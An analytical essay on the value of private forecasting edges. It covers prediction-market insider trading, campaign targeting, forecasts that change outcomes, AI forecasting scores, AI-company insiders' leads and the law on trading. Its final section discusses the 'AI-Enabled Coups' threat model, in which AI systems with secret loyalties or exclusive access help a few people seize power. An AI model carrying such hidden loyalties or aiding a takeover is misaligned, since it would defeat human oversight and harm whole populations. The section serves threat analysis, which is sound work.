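In April 2026 American prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier, with betting on a raid he had helped plan. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market Bets*, he opened a Polymarket account in late December 2025 and staked about $33,000 on contracts, including one on whether Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would be out by 31 January. American forces captured Maduro on 3 January, and Van Dyke allegedly made about $410,000. If the allegations are true, his profit came entirely from secret information. Reports of unusual trading appeared shortly after the raid.

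In other cases, the evidence is suspicious timing. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new accounts that made about $1.2 million from the American and Israeli strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. One placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike by that day. New accounts also made hundreds of thousands of dollars from well-timed bets on an April ceasefire between the United States and Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The bettors in both cases most likely had secret information, but timing alone cannot prove it.

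Mitts and Ofir also looked for a wider pattern in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets on politics and many other subjects. They scored each trader's bets in each market on size, profit, timing and direction, and flagged 210,718 cases. These had a win rate of about 70% and an estimated abnormal profit of $143 million, or about $680 per case. Because profit was one of the criteria, the flagged bets would have won unusually often even if nobody had inside information. Mitts and Ofir accept that they cannot rule out coincidence, but they think the true total is higher because their method misses small bets and traders who try to avoid detection.

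*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises another study, by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. Trades by about 3% of accounts caused most of the price movement towards the right answer, while only 1,950 accounts looked like possible insiders. Those accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, according to the news site crypto.news, but they bet on too few events to explain the market's overall accuracy. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that 44% of skilled traders still qualified as skilled in data that had not been used to select them.

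Insiders have their greatest advantage on questions of timing. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. A good forecaster may conclude that a strike on Iran is likely this year, but she can rarely tell which week it will come. Suppose she correctly gives a strike by Saturday a 30% chance when the price is 17%. She has a 13-point edge, and by Kelly's formula she should stake 16% of her capital, for a growth rate of about 5%. An insider who is certain of the strike can stake everything and multiply his money almost six times, if the market can absorb the bet.

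Trading on good judgment carries much less legal risk than trading on inside information. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal Enforcement Priorities Signal Risk To Prediction Market Users* notes that courts have not settled whether American commodities law covers prediction markets, but prosecutors are already applying it to insiders. Under the rule Mitts and Ofir discuss, traders may still use information they obtained lawfully and without deception.

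### Where to spend limited effort

Someone who wants to change a political outcome can use forecasts to avoid wasting effort where the result is already settled. In American presidential elections, nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. A few thousand extra votes therefore matter only if they change who wins the state and that state decides the presidency. In *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy* (2008), the economist David Strömberg modeled how campaigns should divide their effort among states, based on each state's electoral votes, its forecast result and the uncertainty of that forecast.

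A close state is not necessarily a decisive one, as two invented states show:

| State | Chance of a close result | Chance that the state is decisive if it is close | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 1% |

State B usually favours the other party, so if the candidate is close to winning there, she has probably won enough other states to win the election. A campaign that looked only at closeness would rate State A one and a half times as important as State B, when it is nine times as important.

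Campaigns already behave much as the model predicts, with a correlation of 0.9 between predicted and actual visits to states in both 2000 and 2004. A campaign with slightly better forecasts than its rival's might therefore change few of its plans. Strömberg (2024), in *The Electoral College*, reports that California received 12% of visits in 1976 and New York 10%, but neither received any in 2020. He attributes campaigns' growing focus on a few states to political polarisation and to better polling, which helps candidates identify safe states early. But when both parties have good polls, they concentrate on the same few states, where their efforts partly cancel out.

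The value of a forecast also depends on how much the effort it guides can achieve. Suppose a group can fund campaigns in five of twenty districts. Its candidates are narrowly behind in five of them, and funding gives each of those candidates a 20% chance of turning defeat into victory. Funding changes nothing in the other fifteen.

| How the group chooses districts | Close districts funded | Expected seats gained |
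|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.25 on average | 0.25 |
| With an ordinary forecast | 3 | 0.6 |
| With a better forecast | 4 | 0.8 |
| With a perfect forecast | 5 | 1.0 |

With the better forecast, the group can expect to win only 0.2 more seats than with the ordinary one, and a perfect forecast would raise that gain to 0.4. If funding had a 5% chance of changing the result in a close district, instead of 20%, the better forecast would add 0.05 seats. The group could also gain about 0.2 seats by keeping its ordinary forecast if more effective campaigning raised funding's chance of success from 20% to 27%.

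A fifth of a seat could still be valuable. If control of the legislature depends on a single seat in one election out of ten, the better forecast raises the party's chance of control by about two percentage points. That may be worth far more than the forecast costs, although the group would probably never find out whether the forecast had changed the result.

Governments have more powerful ways to influence voters than a group with money for five campaigns. Strömberg reviews evidence that presidents have favoured battleground states when declaring disasters, which releases federal aid, and have favoured those states' industries in trade policy. Foreign governments can target the same places. After the Trump administration introduced tariffs, the European Union retaliated with a tariff on orange juice, which affected Florida, and China targeted soybeans, which farmers grow in Iowa, Ohio and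 Minnesota. A government that knew a year early which state would be decisive could do much more with that knowledge than a small private group, but it would also need a causal forecast of how voters would respond to its actions.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can affect the event it predicts. It can be self-defeating if a candidate looks so certain to win that some of her supporters don't bother to vote. A forecast that a coup will succeed can be self-fulfilling, because officers who hear it may be more likely to join. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes found experimental evidence that forecasts of a candidate's chance of victory make people more certain of the result and reduce turnout. Experiments cannot show how large the effect is in a real election, where people have other reasons to vote.

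A forecaster can sometimes allow for the public's response to a forecast. Suppose that a candidate has an 80% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, and that her chance falls by 0.4 percentage points for every point in the published probability. If the forecaster publishes 80%, her true chance drops to 48%, and if the forecaster publishes 48%, it is 61%. Only a forecast of about 57% remains correct after people have read it. To find that number, the forecaster must know how people respond to forecasts as well as how they would have voted without one.

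A group can avoid this problem by keeping its forecast private, but its actions may still reveal the forecast. When Théo's bets raised Trump's odds, other people could see the change without seeing his surveys. Bets on a secret military operation could warn the target, since a government that fears an attack can watch the price of contracts on it. Private forecasts can also affect turnout when campaigns use them to decide which states to target. Strömberg cites estimates that the 2012 presidential campaigns raised turnout in heavily targeted states by 7 to 8 percentage points, so turnout may be lower in a state that both parties' forecasters consider safe.

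Acting on a forecast also makes its accuracy harder to judge. Suppose a group gives a bill a 30% chance of passing, lobbies for it as a result, and succeeds. The forecast has a squared error of 0.49, even though it may have been right and useful.

### Accuracy on elections, coups and policy

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared thousands of late polls in American state elections with the results. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the polls' stated margins of error implied. With no other evidence, a candidate who has 51% of the two-party vote in one such poll has about a 61% chance of winning. Averaging many polls removes only part of this error, because polls of the same election tend to be wrong in the same direction.

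Just before the 2024 election, the leading statistical models gave Trump about a 50% chance, while Polymarket gave him about 60%. His victory gave Polymarket the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.25, but a single result is very weak evidence that its forecast was better. Théo's bets may have caused part of the difference between the forecasts.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts often predicted world politics less accurately than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Superforecasters later showed that some people can do much better on geopolitical questions. But their records mostly cover questions resolved within about a year, on subjects ranging from elections to border clashes, so good overall scores do not show how well anyone predicts a particular kind of event, such as a coup.

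Coups are hard to predict because they are rare. If 2% of countries have a coup attempt each year, a forecaster who gives every country a 2% chance gets a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent even though the forecasts don't show where a coup is likely. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a model that distinguished countries that would soon suffer civil war or another serious crisis from stable ones with over 80% accuracy, two years ahead. Suppose a model identified coups equally well. Among 200 countries, it would correctly flag about three of the four with coup attempts, but it would also flag about 39 of the other 196, so only about one warning in thirteen would be right. These warnings could help an embassy decide which countries to watch, but an investor could rarely justify a large bet on them.

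For AI, Li and colleagues report separate Brier scores for politics and geopolitics on questions that closed after mid-2025:

| Model | Politics (48–64 questions) | Geopolitics (28–34 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 0.147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.165 | 0.138 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.179 | 0.102 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.219 | 0.229 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than its older counterpart on both subjects, and its error on geopolitics was more than twice as large. A few confident mistakes could explain the difference. Giving a 95% probability to an event that does not happen adds 0.90 to the total squared error, so five such mistakes in 34 questions raise the average by 0.13. These scores are weak evidence of whether AI has an edge in politics, because the models had no search tool and the study did not compare their forecasts with human ones.

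The best AI systems were about level with the best humans in the 2026 tournaments, and the market price beat the AIA Forecaster in the 2025 test. These results combine many subjects, so the systems could be better or worse at politics than their overall results suggest.

Forecasts of policy decisions already have buyers. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the start-up Mantic provides a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, and that it has also worked for the British government. Sales are not evidence of accuracy, and policy is particularly difficult to forecast competitively because a few officials often make the decision and some of them know it before the public does. If a forecaster gives a new regulation a 70% chance and the market price suddenly falls from 60% to 30% without any news, she may have found a bargain, but she may also be betting against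 someone who has read the decision.

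## What insiders at an AI developer could gain

Staff at the company that built a better forecasting system would probably be the first people to use it. A few of them could make a lot of money from it, if they found a legal way to trade. They would find it much harder to turn forecasts into power, because their lead would probably last only months and a forecast does not provide the people or authority to carry out a plan.

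### How long the private lead lasts

A private lead is the time during which a group has a forecasting capability that its rivals cannot obtain. It starts when staff can use a new model, and ends when the company releases that model or a competitor catches up. AI companies do not regularly publish how long their private leads last, but past releases give a rough idea. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026), so staff had some version of o3 at least four months before the public did.

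Releases have since become more frequent. The same table lists six versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and April 2026, or about one every seven weeks. This may have shortened the lead, unless companies hold back their best models for longer.

Rivals without access to the newest model can use specialised forecasting systems or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Estimates of the other relevant gaps are:

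| What is behind | What it is behind | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| General models, such as ChatGPT and Claude | Specialised forecasting systems | 6–9 months |
| Open-weight models, in general ability | The best closed models | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, in cyber capabilities | The best closed models | 6–7 months |

The six-month figure in the first row comes from Astral Codex Ten. The nine-month figure is an older estimate by Metaculus, and several people in the field told Alexander that it was too low. Under either estimate, an employee who asked an unreleased model for a probability without using a scaffold might do worse than a start-up with a good scaffold and an older public model. The insiders would need their own scaffold, but Liang's victory in the Metaculus Cup suggests that one good programmer could build it in a few weeks.

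The four-month gap in general ability is an average since January 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap depends on the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a different figure for cyber capabilities. Nobody has published a figure for forecasting. If insiders were four months ahead of the public models and open-weight models were another four months behind, a rival limited to open-weight models would be eight months behind the insiders.

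A lead in months can be roughly converted into an edge in percentage points. Alexander's figures imply that AI forecasters were gaining about five points every six months on a scale where professionals score about 35. Astral Codex Ten's estimates of the ceiling, on the same scale, imply that a five-point lead is worth a typical difference of about 8 percentage points. A four-month lead would be worth 6 or 7. These edges are similar to that of the AIA Forecaster blend over prices in heavily traded markets. The estimate depends on the rough arithmetic behind Alexander's scale, and progress above the human level could slow down, or speed up and make a four-month lead worth more.

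When a company releases one model, its staff may already be using the next. A company that stayed ahead could keep an edge over the public for years, even though each model was exclusive only for months. But staff at competing AI companies have unreleased models too, so the insiders might have no lead over them.

### Trading profits and an AI company's finances

The most profitable trading firms still earn amounts that would matter to an AI company. Jane Street, which trades for itself, had net trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025. It earned over $40 billion in the first seven months of 2026, despite losing $15 billion in July, according to International Business Times UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026). These figures are before pay and other costs; in the first quarter of 2026, its profit was $10.3 billion on revenue of $16.1 billion. Some of this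 came from its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic.

Anthropic's own figures show how fast the comparison is changing. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives its revenue as $4.59 billion for the whole of 2025, less than Medallion's trading profit in 2018. Here are the amounts side by side:

| Amount | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Medallion's trading profit, 2018 | 7.6 |
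| Jane Street's net trading revenue, 2025 | 39.6 |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses, third quarter of 2026 | 10 |
| Anthropic's spending commitments, up to 2045 | 895.4 |

The quarterly revenue and the commitments come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and the quarterly expenses from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

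If ten insiders used a secret forecasting system to earn $1 billion a year, about an eighth of Medallion's 2018 profit, and split it equally, each would get $100 million a year. That $1 billion is less than six days of Anthropic's revenue, or about nine days of its spending on compute and infrastructure. Even if the system earned as much every year as Medallion did in 2018, it would take 118 years to cover Anthropic's commitments.

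Earning $1 billion would also be very hard. With an edge of 8 points, a bettor who started with $1 million would need to make about 540 even-money bets, one after another, to reach $1 billion. That is more than four a day for four months. Long before then, she would hit the capacity limits that kept Medallion at about $10 billion. Jane Street's revenue is a poor guide to what she could earn, because it also depends on large amounts of capital, fast trading systems and experienced traders.

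The company would usually do better to sell the model. If keeping it secret for an extra four months cost Anthropic 10% of its revenue, it would lose about $2.3 billion at the third-quarter rate. Using the model privately costs little only while the company is holding it back anyway, for example to test its safety.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the best-known example of someone who turned views about AI into money. OpenAI fired him from his research job in April 2024. He then published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he predicted that AI would progress very rapidly and need enormous amounts of chips, electricity and data-centre space. According to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), a German article on his investments, he started a hedge fund based on these predictions, also called Situational Awareness, in late 2024 with about $225 million.

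It gained 193% after fees in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. Then it lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, which left it up 88.5% for the year to September, as International Business Times UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports. An investor who put in $100 at the start of 2025 would have had:

| Date | Value of the investment |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $293 |
| End of June 2026 | $1,579 |
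| End of September 2026 | $552 |

Most of the fund's money earned a lower return than the original $225 million. That sum would have grown to about $3.6 billion by June 2026, but the fund held about $45 billion at its peak, including loans and private stakes, so most of the $45 billion must have come from later investors and lenders. Someone who invested at the end of June had $35 left of every $100 three months later.

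The fund nearly collapsed because it had borrowed heavily. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what happened in July, when prices of AI-related shares fell and banks demanded more collateral for their loans. Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise the money, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders had also worked out what he owned and bet against it, expecting him to have to sell. The trading firm Citadel eventually bought most of his public portfolio at more than 10% below market value. According to the German article, the shares he had sold rose by 20% or more that day.

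He could have been right about AI and still borrowed too much. For an investor who holds *f* dollars of shares for every dollar of her own, the growth rate is approximately

*G* = *μf* − *σ*²*f*²/2,

where *μ* is the shares' expected annual return above the interest on the loans and *σ* is their volatility. Suppose *μ* is 40%, which is extremely optimistic, and *σ* is 60%. The best *f* is *μ*/*σ*², or about 1.1, so she should borrow almost nothing. At *f* = 4, roughly the fund's level according to the German article, she would typically lose about 70% of her money in a year. With that much borrowing, a fall of 17% in share prices is enough to cause a loss of 67%, which is what the fund lost in July.

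Aschenbrenner has largely accepted this diagnosis. In a November letter to investors, he blamed the way he had built the fund rather than his predictions about AI. Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* reports that Aschenbrenner is hiring a chief risk officer and expects to borrow less if he borrows again. But his predictions have not clearly been profitable since then. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) cites a CNBC analysis that found every holding it examined from the fund's end-September filing had since fallen. One had lost 58% in October alone. The fund may have sold some of them before they fell.

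The fund's record is weak evidence of forecasting skill. The shares it held mostly depended on the same prediction about AI spending, so they amounted to little more than one large bet. Borrowing increased both gains and losses. Many other funds had a view about AI in 2024, and the public has heard most about the one with the most dramatic results.

Aschenbrenner's fund is even weaker evidence of what a secret model could earn. He had left OpenAI before he started it, and none of these reports suggests that he used an unreleased model. His essay was public, so any investor could have made the same bet. The early returns suggest that someone who understands AI can know something the market does not. That would fit top forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress. For example, Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems,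 a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. A researcher who had seen an unreleased model's proofs might have known that the chance was higher, but trading on that knowledge could be a crime.

### What staff may trade on

American prosecutors already apply fraud law to people who bet on their employers' secrets. In May 2026 they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, over bets on who would top the company's list of the year's most-searched people. They allege that he looked up the unpublished rankings on internal systems, risked about $2.7 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026) explains the legal theory behind this case and that of Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the Maduro raid. The theory is that someone who obtains important secret information through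 a position of trust may not use it to trade event contracts for personal benefit. It covers secrets from private companies as well as listed ones, and the charges rest mainly on the antifraud provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act.

Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (February 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. It draws on reporting by the magazine WIRED, which also cited an analysis by the data firm Unusual Whales that found 77 suspicious positions on events involving OpenAI. In the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of more than $309,000. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that the bettors worked at OpenAI or knew anyone who did.

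The law on shares is older and better established. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, so its staff cannot legally use unpublished results to trade them. They may also be liable if they use their employer's secrets to trade other companies' shares. In 2024 a California jury found Matthew Panuwat, an executive at a drug company, liable for buying options on a competitor after learning that his own company was about to be taken over. An AI researcher who knew of a large unannounced chip order and bought shares in the supplier could face a similar claim.

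It is unclear how a court would treat trading on an unreleased model's forecast, because none of these reported cases involved one. Suppose an employee gives the model only newspaper articles, and it returns a 70% chance that a minister will resign. No one has told her a secret fact, but the forecast is not public, it may be commercially valuable, and she could get it only through her job. Prosecutors relied on similar features of Google's search data. Even if the trade were legal, her employer might dismiss her. OpenAI's policy, for example, bans staff from using any non-public information in outside financial markets.

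The company itself would be in a stronger position, because using its own model would not betray its own trust. It could openly set up a trading business, provided it did not use customers' or partners' secrets. But the profits would belong to the company, and regulators and competitors would know about the business.

Bets also leave evidence, because Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can follow an account without knowing who owns it. According to the complaints, Spagnuolo's predictions were almost all correct, which is rare for an honest forecaster. Someone who wins 64% of her bets has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of winning 20 in a row. A forecasting edge is easier to hide than a secret fact because it also produces many losing bets. Large profits would still attract attention, as would repeated bets just before a company's own announcements.

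### Using forecasts to run the company

Insiders with authority could use a secret system to make better decisions for the company about prices, products and data centres. If those decisions raised Anthropic's revenue by 1%, the gain would be worth about $170 million a quarter. No market would limit the size of the gain, and no trading law would forbid using the system this way. Nobody has measured whether better forecasts could produce such a gain, but even a small improvement would matter to a company committing hundreds of billions of dollars.

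The insiders would first need to find questions on which their unreleased model's forecast differed from those of public systems and the difference would change a decision. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040. It gave a probability of 7% after five minutes and cited 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. If an unreleased model also gave about 8%, it would add nothing on this question. A company would have little trouble paying for forecasts, since a thousand questions would cost $8,000 at FutureSearch's price of $8 each.

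AI may also help find questions worth forecasting. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News that the most advanced systems can write their own questions about the future. Astral Codex Ten predicts that better question-finding and better forecasting together will bring a larger advantage than either would alone. For instance, a system might identify that a planned data centre depends on one power line and then estimate the chance of a delay, while a rival with an equally accurate system might never consider the power line.

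Someone also has to act on the answer. A chief executive who learns that a law will probably pass can change the company's plans, which a junior researcher cannot do, but she needs lawyers, engineers and salespeople to carry out the change. Each person who learns the reason for it could leak the secret. If each has a 2% chance of doing so in a year, the chance of a leak is about 18% for a group of ten and 64% for a group of fifty. The Allies reduced this risk with Ultra by telling very few commanders, but a company would find it hard to keep such secrets from staff who maintain the model and can see how people use it.

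There is little evidence that AI companies already rely on unreleased models in this way. According to a footnote in an Astral Codex Ten post, one of the post's reviewers suggested that the companies were making strategic decisions on such models' advice. The footnote describes the reviewer as having good judgment but minimal inside information. No company has confirmed the claim, and it is very weak evidence.

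It is still plausible that AI companies use their own models' forecasts to set strategy. Anthropic says that more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026 came from Claude, so its staff rely on AI for important work. Mantic's customers already pay for forecasts about regulation, and executives at AI companies have very likely asked their newest models about a competitor's plans. But writing code is very different from setting strategy, and an executive who asks a model for advice may well ignore it. Better evidence would be records showing that a company changed a major decision because of a model's forecast.

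### Exclusive access and political power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that sole access to advanced AI could allow a few people to take over a country. In the past, anyone who seized power needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of their work. The researchers list strategic planning, weapons design, persuasion and cyber-attacks among the capabilities that could help. Forecasting would be useful for planning, but it is not central to their argument.

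*What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Davidson, puts the chance of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years at about 10%. The estimate covers three routes: AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access. It is a personal judgment about systems far more capable than today's forecasters, so it provides almost no evidence about a group whose probabilities are 8 points better than its rivals'.

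A group of insiders could use better forecasts to choose when to act, or to work out which officials would resist. Suppose the group's plan needs five independent steps to succeed, each with a 50% chance, so that the whole plan has about a 3% chance. If better forecasts raised each step's chance to 55%, the plan's chance would rise to about 5%. That is a large relative improvement, but the plan would still have about a 95% chance of failing, and the group could learn this from an accurate forecast.

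Rivals with ordinary AI tools would also remove much of the advantage. Barak and Edelman, who expect superior foresight to matter less over long horizons, argue that human leaders could use AI tools of their own to keep up. The arithmetic of forecasting supports them. Suppose that a secret system's probabilities typically differ by 20 points from those of a rival without AI, and that a public system's differ from his by 18. If the secret system knows everything the public one does, its remaining edge over a rival who uses the public system is

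√(20² − 18²) ≈ 9 points.

In even-money bets, a public system only slightly less accurate than the insiders' reduces their growth rate from about 8% to 1.5% per bet, which removes about four fifths of their advantage.

This reply is weaker if rivals do not use the available tools. A government ministry might take years to adopt a forecasting system, while insiders could use theirs on the first day. The developer also decides when to release a model and who can use it, so it could keep its best systems from the people most likely to oppose it. Open-weight models limit this power, because a developer cannot take them away from its rivals. They would offer less protection if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a few months' lead became an enormous difference in ability. *AI-Enabled Coups* focuses mainly on that possibility.

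A government with the same lead would be more dangerous than a few employees, because it already has an army, a civil service and laws to protect its secrets. Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better forecasting systems, but he offered no evidence that either does.
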